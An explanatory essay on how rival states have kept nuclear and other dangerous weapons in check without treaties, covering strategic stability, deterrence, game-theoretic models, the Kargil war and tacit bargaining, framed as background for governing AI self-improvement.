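# How states keep dangerous technologies in check without treaties, and what carries over to AI self-improvement

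## What stability without a treaty means

The United States and Russia have had no treaty limit on their long-range nuclear weapons since New START expired in February 2026, the first such gap in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). The United States and China have begun to talk about the dangers of advanced AI, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

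Rival states have often kept dangerous technologies in check without a treaty. Sometimes each feared the other's retaliation, sometimes they settled into an unwritten bargain, and sometimes one side announced a halt and the other followed. They monitored each other with satellites, seismometers and spies. Not all of this restraint lasted. It is an open question whether the same means could work on AI self-improvement, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce more capable AI systems.

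### Strategic stability

Strategic stability combines crisis stability, in which no rival gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability, in which no rival gains by racing to build more or better weapons in peacetime. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* gives the same two conditions for nuclear-armed adversaries.

The word "stability" came from physics. Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to found the theory, recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that strategists meant an equilibrium that recovers after a disturbance. The disturbance they worried about was a crisis between states whose nuclear forces could not survive an attack. If country A keeps its bombers on a few open airfields, country B could destroy them by striking first. A's leaders know this, so in a crisis they have a reason to launch before they lose the bombers.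 B's leaders can foresee this, which gives them a reason to launch even earlier. A war could start this way even if neither side wants one. A state that can retaliate after any attack has no such reason to hurry, which is why Cold War strategists cared so much about submarines and hardened silos.

Governments use the term "strategic stability" loosely. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports that Edward Warner, an American representative at the New START talks, distinguished three usages: the narrow one above, the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states, and peaceful and harmonious relations generally. Russian officials sometimes lean towards the broader senses, and much of the Chinese literature holds that the concept presupposes a balance that China and the United States lack. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) treats a 1990 joint statement as the first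 time Washington and Moscow agreed on a use of the term, some twenty years after they began negotiating over strategic arms.

Acton defines the term even more narrowly. He calls a deterrence relationship stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Crisis stability and arms-race stability then both concern this fear, and differ in how quickly a state acts on it. A frightened state can raise its alert level within hours or days, as China's defence minister Lin Biao did in October 1969 when he feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Over months, it can move weapons it already has. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev learned early in 1962 that Washington had examined a first-strike plan, and Acton lists this among the reasons he decided to send missiles to Cuba. Over years, a state can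 build new submarines and mobile launchers. States also race for advantage, a motive Acton's definition deliberately excludes. The wider definition includes it, which matters for AI because a government may want the lead for its own sake.

Critics such as the political scientist David Yost object that force posture seldom decides whether states go to war. Acton agrees, but argues that once relations have broken down for some other reason, it is much better if nobody feels pressure to shoot first.

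Stability is one of several aims of arms control. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence of war if it comes (passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Larsen and Wirtz report in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009) that most analysts put preventing war first. Having fewer weapons is not one of these aims, and an agreement could even let both sides add weapons that can survive an attack, if this made a first strike less tempting. Larsen and Wirtz also note that politicians and the public came to expect a formal treaty, inspections and an enforcement mechanism, but that arms control does not always need them, since states can act unilaterally and cooperate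 implicitly.

### The security dilemma and two games

Two states can need help to reach restraint even when both would be better off with it. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A government that fears attack buys missiles. Its neighbour can't tell that the purchase was made out of fear, so it assumes the worst and buys its own, which seems to confirm the first government's fear. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with showing how this process can lead states with compatible basic goals to compete and even go to war.

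Not everyone accepts that the route explains much. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* describes how Reagan administration officials traced the danger to aggressive and untrustworthy Soviet leaders and gave little weight to the security dilemma. They concluded that the United States needed superior forces. The disagreement matters in practice because restraint calms a frightened rival but may embolden a greedy one. Two simple games show the difference. In each, countries A and B choose either restraint or building. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and the numbers are illustrative.

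In the prisoner's dilemma, each side likes best to build while the other holds back:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by restraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by restraining. So A builds no matter what it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. A promise doesn't change this, because each side would want to break it even if it were certain the other would keep its word.

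The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but a hunter who runs off after a hare gets a small meal and leaves the others with nothing. Here each side likes mutual restraint best:

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to restrain if B restrains and to build if B builds, so its choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B restraining. Restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should restrain when *p* is above one half. If being caught unarmed is a catastrophe, with a payoff of −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths. Two countries that both prefer restraint can therefore still race, because neither is sure enough that the other will restrain. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security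 Dilemma*, uses the stag hunt to illustrate how states with no authority to enforce international law may fail to cooperate even when all of them would be content with things as they are.

The remedy depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a state only has to convince its rival that it will hold back, and it may be able to do that with an announcement or by letting the rival see its factories. In a prisoner's dilemma, the consequences of cheating have to change, and repeating the game is one way to change them. Suppose that the game recurs every year, that each side values next year's payoff at a fraction *w* of this year's, and that after one betrayal both sides build forever. Steady restraint is then worth 3/(1 − *w*) and cheating is worth 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*), so restraint is at least as good as cheating when *w* is at least one half. The argument fails if a single betrayal can win the whole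 contest, because there is no later round in which to punish it. Technology can also turn one game into the other. A secret build-up gains little when each side has missiles that no attack can destroy, and if the payoff for building alone in the first table falls from 4 to 2.5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

These models leave a lot out. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate for the problem they are meant to explain. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, which compares unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to slow an arms race, adds several kinds of uncertainty, including poor intelligence and deliberate misrepresentation. A state that hopes to exploit its rival has good reason to pretend that it only wants reassurance. Still, the tables are useful for asking what problem a given arrangement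 is supposed to solve.

### From ratified treaty to plain self-interest

Restraint can rest on very different footings. The table orders them from the most binding to the least.

| Arrangement | What holds a state to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | International and domestic law | New START, until February 2026 |
| Signed but unratified treaty | A weaker legal duty, and reputation | The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, for the United States |
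| Political declaration | The leaders' word, given jointly | The Reagan–Gorbachev statement of 1985 |
| Parallel unilateral statements | Each leader's own word, and the hope of a match | The US and Soviet nuclear initiatives of 1991–1992 |
| Tacit understanding | The expectation that the other side will reciprocate | The bargain over Berlin after 1962 |
| Each side's own interest | Nothing beyond that interest | The move to hardened missile silos |

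An arrangement can bind a state but restrict it very little. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* points out that a 1971 US–Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war is still in force, but it addresses miscalculation and doesn't limit arsenals. Declarations sometimes have an effect too. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with helping to prepare the ground for treaties in 1987 and 1991. It may have, but the order of events alone cannot prove it. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin made a similar pledge in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised talks on nuclear risks, but set no timetable for them. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin's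 remark that the text would not force countries to comply.

A tacit understanding is a limit that both sides observe because each expects the other to. They reach it through conduct and never write it down as an agreement. The hardest distinction to draw is between a tacit understanding and mere self-interest, because in both cases an outsider sees only that two states are not doing something. A simple test is whether either side would act differently if the other stopped observing the limit.

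The United States and the Soviet Union each made their nuclear missiles harder to destroy because it suited them, without any bargain, and both were safer for it. Early American missiles, the Atlas and the Titan, could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive. The United States replaced them with the quick-launching Minuteman in dispersed, hardened silos and with Polaris missiles on submarines. Schelling lists these changes among the unilateral efforts to stabilise deterrence. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were making their forces invulnerable as well, but the United States would still have wanted missiles that could survive an attack if the Soviets had left theirs exposed.

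The arrangement over Berlin does pass the test, with some qualifications. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in tracing the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 largely to Soviet fear of a West Germany with nuclear weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet officials working on the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 reached an implicit understanding that Moscow would leave West Berlin alone as long as West Germany stayed non-nuclear, and vice versa. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, thought that the Soviets might treat a West German nuclear force as a cause for war, and renewed Soviet pressure on Berlin would have given West Germany a reason to want one. The qualifications are that the understanding accompanied a written treaty, that diplomats reached it through talks, and that West Germany had a reason of its own to comply, since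 it depended on American protection.

Most real cases are probably mixed in this way. The test also concerns something that did not happen, so the evidence has to come from private records or from an occasion when one side did stop. The test is still useful because the two kinds of restraint end for different reasons. Self-interested restraint ends when the interest changes, whatever the rival does. A tacit understanding can also end because one side wrongly believes that the other has cheated.

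### What a treaty adds and what it costs

A treaty makes limits precise. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles, and VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* notes that it also provided for on-site verification. A state that stays under a number knows it has complied, and so does its rival. Looser arrangements leave room for honest disagreement. When Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, one investor asked whether the text defined an "incident". Inspectors can also learn what satellites cannot show, such as how many warheads a missile carries. Ratification gives the limits force in domestic law, so they bind ministries and later governments as well as the leader who signed.

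A treaty can also create a forum for resolving disputes. According to Gallagher, Schelling and Halperin thought of compliance as a continuing negotiation rather than a matter for a court. The parties would discuss what the rules meant, whether a state was following them, why it might not be, and how to fix the problem. Rivals without such a forum have to settle these questions through public accusations or during a crisis. Freedman warns that an understanding reached in a crisis may come too late and be too ambiguous, which is an argument for negotiating while relations are calm.

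In *Nuclear Deterrence*, Arbatov argues that deterrence supports international security only in combination with negotiated limits, and that without them it endlessly fuels the arms race. Trenin, who expected the treaties to lapse, wanted strategic stability to rest partly on unilateral and parallel restraint, along with open channels of communication. Arbatov is surely right that deterrence alone sets no ceiling on arsenals, but we need to look at the historical cases to judge whether only a treaty can set one.

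Despite these benefits, treaties take years and can be politically difficult to ratify. Gallagher recounts that many former advocates of binding agreements decided in the 1990s that voluntary measures and joint projects could reduce nuclear dangers faster. Domestic opponents can also block a treaty by insisting on terms that the other state will never accept. Even when a treaty is ratified, its supporters may have had to present it as a way to get ahead of the other state. To win the Senate over to the 1963 test ban, McNamara argued that it might widen the American lead, since the United States was better at the underground testing that the treaty still allowed.

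Treaties are also rigid. Negotiators limit things that both sides can count, and engineers keep improving everything else. Cameron relates that by 1985 Schelling was complaining that arms control had gone wrong, with the two governments arguing over numbers of weapons while accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads available for each target kept changing. These could make a disarming first strike look feasible.

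## Mutual deterrence: what it holds in place and what it does not

Better accuracy and more warheads for each target, the trends that worried Schelling in 1985, are dangerous because they weaken what mutual deterrence depends on. Deterring a rival means persuading it not to do something by making it expect to end up worse off if it does. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm afterwards. A missile submarine, for example, can't stop an attack on Chicago, but it can destroy cities in return. Deterrence by denial convinces the rival that its attack would fail, for instance because the defender has enough troops to hold the border. Strategists long treated deterrence and defence as separate subjects, but Snyder tried to bring them into one framework in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961).

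Deterrence between nuclear powers rests mainly on the threat of punishment, because a defence that lets even a few warheads through has failed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) found an air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb discouraging, but thought the same defence might be more than enough for bomber bases, since the surviving bombers could guarantee prohibitive damage to the attacker. Denial is therefore still useful for protecting the means of punishment.

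### The premises and their weak points

The case that two nuclear states deter each other rests on four premises:

1. Enough of each side's forces would survive a surprise attack to do intolerable damage in return.
2. The victim would know who had attacked.
3. Each side believes that the other would really retaliate.
4. Each side knows which acts would bring retaliation.

If all of these hold, an attack would bring catastrophe on the attacker, so a government that wants to avoid catastrophe won't attack. This also depends on the government weighing the consequences and expecting to be left alone if it complies. Schelling pointed out that a threat of destruction carries an implied promise not to destroy a rival that complies. If the rival doubts the promise, it may strike first to avoid being disarmed.

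The main objection to the premise about survival is that owning nuclear weapons doesn't guarantee they would survive an attack. In the late 1950s, when many people assumed that two nuclear arsenals would cancel each other out, Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence "is not automatic" and would be much harder to achieve in the 1960s than most believed. A force that is safe today may become vulnerable once a rival has more accurate missiles or better submarine detection. Schelling even hoped that the problem of detecting submarines had no solution, though the US Navy had to keep looking for one in case the Soviets found it.

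Identifying an attacker is easy when a thousand missiles come over the Arctic, but harder after a single explosion that several states might have caused. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on a third party that starts a war between two others through an act whose source is unclear. Such ambiguity is routine at lower levels of violence, where a state can send soldiers across a border and say they are local rebels.

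Threats to retaliate are also hard to believe, because once a country has been destroyed, destroying its enemy won't bring anyone back. Threats made on behalf of an ally are even less credible. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) describes how the growth of Soviet forces in the 1950s undermined the American promise to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons, since the United States was unlikely to risk its own destruction to save France or Germany. It therefore stationed troops and short-range nuclear weapons in the path of a potential Soviet invasion. Schelling explained why this might work even if no president would deliberately choose nuclear war. Governments don't fully control events in a crisis, so a state can threaten a *risk* of war even when it would never threaten certain war, but the risk has to be real.

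Governments can't always tell rivals where the line is, because they can't decide in advance what they would do in every crisis and often don't want to reveal what they have decided. A rival may cross a vague line by mistake, but a precise line shows the rival how much it can get away with.

### First-strike arithmetic

The number of weapons that survive an attack depends heavily on their design. Suppose countries A and B each have 200 missiles in silos, each missile carries five warheads, and one warhead destroys a silo with probability 0.8. If warheads succeed or fail independently, two aimed at the same silo destroy it with probability 1 − 0.2², or 0.96.

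A attacks first and aims two warheads at each of B's silos. This takes 400 warheads, carried by 80 missiles. On average, the attack destroys 192 of B's missiles and leaves 8, while A still has 120.

If each country instead has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, the number of warheads is the same as before, but A no longer has enough to aim two at every silo. If A fires its whole arsenal at 500 silos, two warheads per silo, it destroys 480 missiles and leaves B with 520. A does better by firing its whole arsenal at all 1,000 silos, one warhead per silo, which leaves B with about 200 missiles and A with none.

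| Force on each side | A's attack | Warheads A has left | Warheads B has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 missiles, five warheads each | Two warheads at every silo | 600 | 40 |
| 1,000 missiles, one warhead each | Two warheads at each of 500 silos | 0 | 520 |
| 1,000 missiles, one warhead each | One warhead at every silo | 0 | 200 |

In general, if each missile carries *m* warheads, and *n* warheads aimed at a silo destroy it with probability *K*, each missile fired destroys *mK*/*n* enemy missiles on average. With five warheads per missile and two aimed at each silo, this is 2.4, so A gains on B with every launch. With single-warhead missiles it is 0.48, or 0.8 if A aims only one at each silo, so A uses up more missiles than it destroys. Since both countries had 1,000 warheads throughout, the kind of weapon mattered more than the number. A treaty that only capped warheads at 1,000 would allow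 the more dangerous five-warhead missiles as well as the single-warhead ones.

The calculation leaves out submarines and bombers. Even 40 warheads could destroy 40 cities, which would deter most governments. B might also fire its missiles before A's arrived, though it would have to trust its radar.

Larger arsenals can make deterrence somewhat more stable, which many people find odd. Schelling supposed that a missile has an even chance of destroying another missile, and that the defender needs 100 survivors to deter an attack. If the defender starts with 200, the attacker needs slightly more than 200 missiles to get it below 100. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400, because each additional round of one missile per target only halves what is left. Two large equal forces are therefore safer than two small ones, and a cheat would have to hide far more missiles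 to gain anything. Schelling called the example too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races, but it does show that cutting weapons can sometimes make a first strike easier.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling compared the danger between two exposed bomber forces to the danger between an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks *he* is about to.

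Schelling built a model to test whether a little fear on each side would feed on itself until somebody fired. In the model, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack *h*, being surprised −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side knows the probability *P* that the other will attack when it shouldn't, through madness or an accident. Attacking is then worth *h*(1 − *P*), and waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *hP*, so waiting is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*. If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, waiting is better as long as the risk is below one half. If it is worth nine tenths as much, a risk of more than one tenth makes both sides attack.

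The spiral doesn't appear in this model. Either the original risk is large enough to make somebody attack, or both sides can see that it isn't and have nothing more to fear. Fear does compound once the players rely on imperfect warning systems. A more frightened government will act on weaker evidence, so it is more likely to mistake a flock of seagulls for bombers and retaliate against a country that has done nothing. Its rival then has more to fear and may also act on weaker evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He might have judged differently if Soviet forces could have been destroyed during a short wait.

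The remedy is to reduce *h*, the gain from surprise, and a state can benefit from protecting its enemy against surprise attack. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same reasoning, the United States could have gained from a better Soviet alert system, or from giving up some of its own ability to attack without warning.

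### The stability-instability paradox and Kargil

If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel free to start a smaller one. The military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited aggression more likely. This argument later became known as the stability-instability paradox. During the Cold War it mostly worried NATO, which believed that the Soviet Union had the stronger army in Europe and might use it if American nuclear threats no longer seemed credible.

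The 1999 war at Kargil, in the mountains of Kashmir, is the obvious test of mutual deterrence. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Early the next year, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border, and took a strip of territory 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a front of about 150 kilometres. Pakistan claimed that they were irregular fighters, but they belonged to the army's Northern Light Infantry. More than 1,000 people died in battle. India fought to recover the ground but never crossed the Line of Control, and Pakistan withdrew in July under a US-brokered arrangement.

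At first sight, the evidence supports the stability-instability paradox. Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* quotes an Indian government review, which concluded that nuclear weapons had possibly ruled out a major conventional war, but only up to a threshold, and that Pakistan had exploited the margin below it.

Kapur accepts that nuclear weapons made Kargil possible, but he thinks the reason is the opposite of the one the paradox gives. On the usual account, limited war is safe because it almost certainly won't become nuclear. That would suit an aggressor with the stronger army, but Pakistan had the weaker one, with about 550,000 active troops against India's 1.17 million, and India would probably have won a long war. If everyone had been sure the war would stay conventional, India could have answered Kargil with a full invasion.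 The danger of escalation protected Pakistan, and it also gave Pakistan hope that frightened outsiders would step in over Kashmir.

Kapur supports this with interviews. Benazir Bhutto, who was Pakistan's prime minister when it began backing the Kashmir insurgency, told him that senior officers were convinced India could not resort to conventional war "because we had nuclear deterrence". She and the other officials were speaking in 2004, some of them about decisions that others had taken, so they may have made the reasoning sound neater than it was. But Kapur's version explains why the weaker country attacked, which the standard version has trouble doing, and it also fits India's behaviour. India responded to a Pakistani attack in Kashmir by widening the war in 1965, before either country had the bomb, but did not widen the conflict in 1999. *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* takes the same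 restraint as evidence that deterrence is robust, and denies that American intervention or concern for India's image can account for it.

If the paradox holds, making nuclear war less likely in South Asia would encourage more small wars, whereas Kapur's argument implies that it would discourage Pakistan, though it might embolden India. He found that after Kargil many Indian officials came to think Pakistan had been exaggerating the nuclear danger. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India accused Pakistan of organising the attack and launched strikes across the international border. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* calls the fighting that followed the most severe confrontation between the two since 1971. It lasted four days and, according to Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), went beyond earlier crises in the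 distances and weapons involved. Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* counts it as the sixth militarised crisis since the 1998 tests, and none of the six became a major war. So far nuclear weapons have kept these conflicts limited, but the level of force used has risen.

### Deterrence restrains use, not building

The scientist Jerome Wiesner wrote in the foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that the United States and the Soviet Union already had enough nuclear explosives to kill each other several times over, and were quickly acquiring the means to deliver them. He had worked on American defence for years and had watched the Soviets match each advance.

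The United States and the Soviet Union both kept building nuclear weapons. According to the US government's declassified count, the American stockpile grew from about 18,600 warheads in 1960 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967. Outside estimates put the Soviet stockpile at roughly 1,600 in 1960 and more than 11,000 in 1970. Over the same decade, the two countries went through the Berlin and Cuban crises without firing a nuclear weapon at each other.

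Deterrence failed to stop the build-up because nobody would have believed a threat to punish it. If the Soviet Union had dug another hundred silos, an American attack in response would have started the war that Washington was trying to prevent. Deterrence also gave each side a reason to build, because it depended on having enough weapons survive an attack to retaliate. When a rival adds warheads, a state needs more missiles, or better hidden ones, to be left with the same number after an attack. The American promise to defend Europe added another reason. Kapur describes how the United States acquired weapons that could destroy Soviet nuclear forces, partly to make that promise more believable. For Moscow, such weapons were hard to tell apart from preparations for a first strike.

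Some of the nuclear buildup made both sides safer, as moving missiles to submarines did, but fear of retaliation did not limit how much they built. This matters for MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), the proposal to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, because MAIM aims to deter development itself.

### Deterrence, luck or a taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and writers who credit deterrence can point to how careful nuclear powers have been with each other. Some have claimed too much for it. Krepon quotes the political scientist Devin Hagerty, who wrote in 1998 that no law of international relations was more ironclad than that nuclear states do not fight wars with one another. A year later India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought a war at Kargil. Krepon, a self-described pessimist about South Asia, says that the US-Soviet and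 India-Pakistan rivals have both been fortunate.

The record is too short to settle how much luck helped prevent nuclear war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since, and the years were independent, the probability of avoiding one until now would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore decent evidence against a very high annual risk, but it would be unsurprising even at a risk that most people would find appalling. Luck and deterrence can also both be part of the explanation, since a country whose weapons can survive an attack has more time to discover that an alarm is false and so depends less on luck.

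John Mueller, another political scientist whom Krepon quotes, doubts that nuclear weapons were fundamental to stability. If the great powers already had no wish to repeat the Second World War, people credit deterrence with preventing a war that no one was about to start.

Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that states have refrained from using nuclear weapons partly because of a norm against it. Her strongest evidence comes from wars in which the enemy had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. She finds from American officials' discussions that many came to regard the weapons as illegitimate, and that others who wanted to use them complained about the political damage it would cause.

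Critics can offer more ordinary reasons for the restraint. North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies, good targets were scarce, and using the bomb would have set a precedent that might later hurt the United States. Tannenwald replies that the political cost was so high largely because people already thought of nuclear weapons as different from other bombs. That seems right, but it makes the norm hard to separate from self-interest, since a president who feels no moral objection may still hold back because others do. The norm also applied only to using the weapons, and governments that observed it went on building them and threatening each other with them.

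## Tacit bargaining: how rivals settle on limits through what they do

In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling argued that enemies can limit their weapons without negotiating. He thought that in a serious limited war, Washington and Moscow would probably both refrain from using nuclear weapons, because each would see that the other might do the same. At the time, both governments often dismissed the idea of fighting such a war without them.

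Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define tacit bargaining as a state's attempt to influence another's policy through its behaviour instead of through formal or informal diplomatic exchange. They call it bargaining rather than coercion because the outcome requires some voluntary cooperation from both sides. For example, a state bargains tacitly when it spares its enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will do the same. Downs and Rocke treat bargaining as more or less tacit, since states rarely rely on actions or words alone.

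Schelling suggested that a government could stop doing something and hold off only as long as its rival did something comparable. He thought arms control agreements worked mainly because each side expected the other to abstain only if both did. The same expectation can sustain an unwritten limit. The United States and the Soviet Union had already suspended nuclear tests without a formal agreement. Each also seemed to keep its bombers behind lines the other could recognise, and neither jammed the other's military communications.

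Schelling noticed that these understandings mostly concerned what the two countries did with their weapons rather than which weapons they owned. He could think of one possible exception, civil defence, which Washington may have neglected partly for fear of starting a race to build shelters.

The physicist Richard Garwin wanted to extend the method to the weapons themselves, though the United States never tried his plan. His 1985 proposal, which Downs and Rocke quote, was for the United States to temporarily put half its strategic forces out of action. It would send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman silos and mothball half its bombers, while adding 400 small single-warhead missiles. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the arrangement would become permanent.

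### Focal points, and why "none" is easier to hold than "some"

Two sides that cannot discuss a limit still have to choose the same one. Schelling argued that they look for what theorists now call a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each expects the other to pick it. He tested the idea on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When people had to name heads or tails and would win only if a partner named the same, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet someone in New York City without agreeing on a place, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon as the time.

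Focal points also worked when the players' interests differed. In one puzzle, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, while matching on tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of the 22 A's and 15 of the 22 B's still chose heads. Most B's accepted the smaller prize because they could see no better way to coordinate. In another puzzle, two commanders each wanted as much territory as possible without a clash, and had to draw their front lines separately on a map. Most drew the line along the river, while the 15 who didn't drew 14 different lines.

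Schelling's military example is poison gas in the Second World War. Germany, Britain and the United States all had gas and did not use it against each other on the battlefield. A 1925 protocol prohibited its use, though the United States had not ratified it. Japan used gas against China, which had little means of replying in kind. Schelling asked what other limit the main belligerents could have reached without talking. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only from artillery shells. Some of these rules might have been fairer or more sensible, but neither side could have guessed which one the other had in mind. Both sides could understand "no gas" without explanation, and even one gas shell would have broken the rule.

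A limit of "some" also gives nobody a reason to stop at any particular amount. Schelling compared this to haggling, where someone who retreats from demanding 60 per cent to demanding 50 can hold firm there, but someone who retreats to 49 seems likely to keep conceding. This helps to explain why tacit limits have been more common on the use of weapons than on their number. A state can refrain from using nuclear weapons altogether, but if it relies on them for deterrence it must own some, and 900 missiles is no more obvious a stopping point than 1,000.

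Simple limits may suit one side much better than the other. A total halt to testing favours whichever country has just finished its tests. Schelling thought the arbitrariness of such limits might even help, since neither side had dictated the terms. But the side that does worse has more to gain from cheating.

### When restraint pays

Even if both sides recognise the same limit, each needs a reason to keep to it. We can model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a round is the time a state needs to observe a change in its rival's behaviour and respond. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) gives the example of an annual arms budget cycle. Let *T* be a state's payoff in a round when it cheats and its rival doesn't, *R* its payoff when both hold back, and *P* when both race, with *T* > *R* > *P*. The discount factor *d* is the weight a state gives to the next round.

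If both sides race forever after one observed violation, restraint is at least as good as cheating when

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If the rival doesn't notice for *k* rounds, the cheater collects *T* in each of them before the racing starts. Cheating is then worth [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *d*ᵏ*P*]/(1 − *d*), against *R*/(1 − *d*) for steady restraint, and the condition becomes

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

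With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is one half, which gives these thresholds:

| Rounds of cheating before the rival responds (*k*) | Lowest *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

Slow detection therefore has much the same effect as impatience. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) reaches the same result in continuous time. If a state discounts the future at a rate *r*, restraint can survive a detection lag of at most (1/*r*) ln[(*T* − *P*)/(*T* − *R*)]. With the payoffs above and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the limit is almost seven years.

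The model allows a seven-year lag, which no defence ministry would accept, because it assumes that the cheater gains only while it is hidden and that the two states are equals again once its rival responds. Suppose instead that a few unseen rounds give the cheater a lasting lead, worth *W* in every later round. If *W* is at least as large as *R*, restraint fails however patient the state is, because the cheater does better before its rival finds out and at least as well afterwards.

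Restraint can then hold only if the rival has a good chance of noticing a breach in time. Suppose a state cares almost entirely about the long run, and gets 3 a round from restraint, 5 from winning and 1 if its rival catches it early. It will hold back only if the chance of early detection is at least 50 per cent. If winning is worth 11 a round, the chance has to be at least 80 per cent.

Unequal limits are also harder to sustain. Suppose mutual restraint gives one side 4 and the other 2, instead of 3 each. The side that gets 2 now needs a discount factor of (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75, even if its rival detects cheating after a single round. Fearon shows that two equally powerful states can most easily enforce limits that divide the benefits evenly. He also points out that states have little reason to negotiate seriously if they expect any deal to collapse. The agreements historians can study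 therefore come mostly from areas where enforcement looked possible, so they probably make cooperation look easier than it is.

### Axelrod's tournaments and the cost of a mistake

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies for the repeated game by asking people to submit computer programs and playing them against each other. The payoffs were 5, 3 and 1, as above, with 0 for a player who held back while its opponent cheated. Game theorists and others sent 14 programs to the first tournament and 62 to the second. Anatol Rapoport's short program, tit for tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

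Tit for tat punishes a violation only once, so it requires more patience than the threat to race forever. An opponent could cheat, accept one round of punishment, and cheat again. This is unprofitable only if *d* is also at least (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), where *S* is the payoff for holding back alone. In Axelrod's game, this raises the threshold from one half to two thirds.

Permanent retaliation did badly in practice, though it looks better in theory. It came seventh of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it ranked last among the 39 programs that never cheated first. Axelrod explains that the program couldn't announce its threat in advance, so opponents that cheated once as a test had no warning that this would end cooperation for good. A government that plans to answer any violation by abandoning all restraint has the same problem if it keeps the plan secret.

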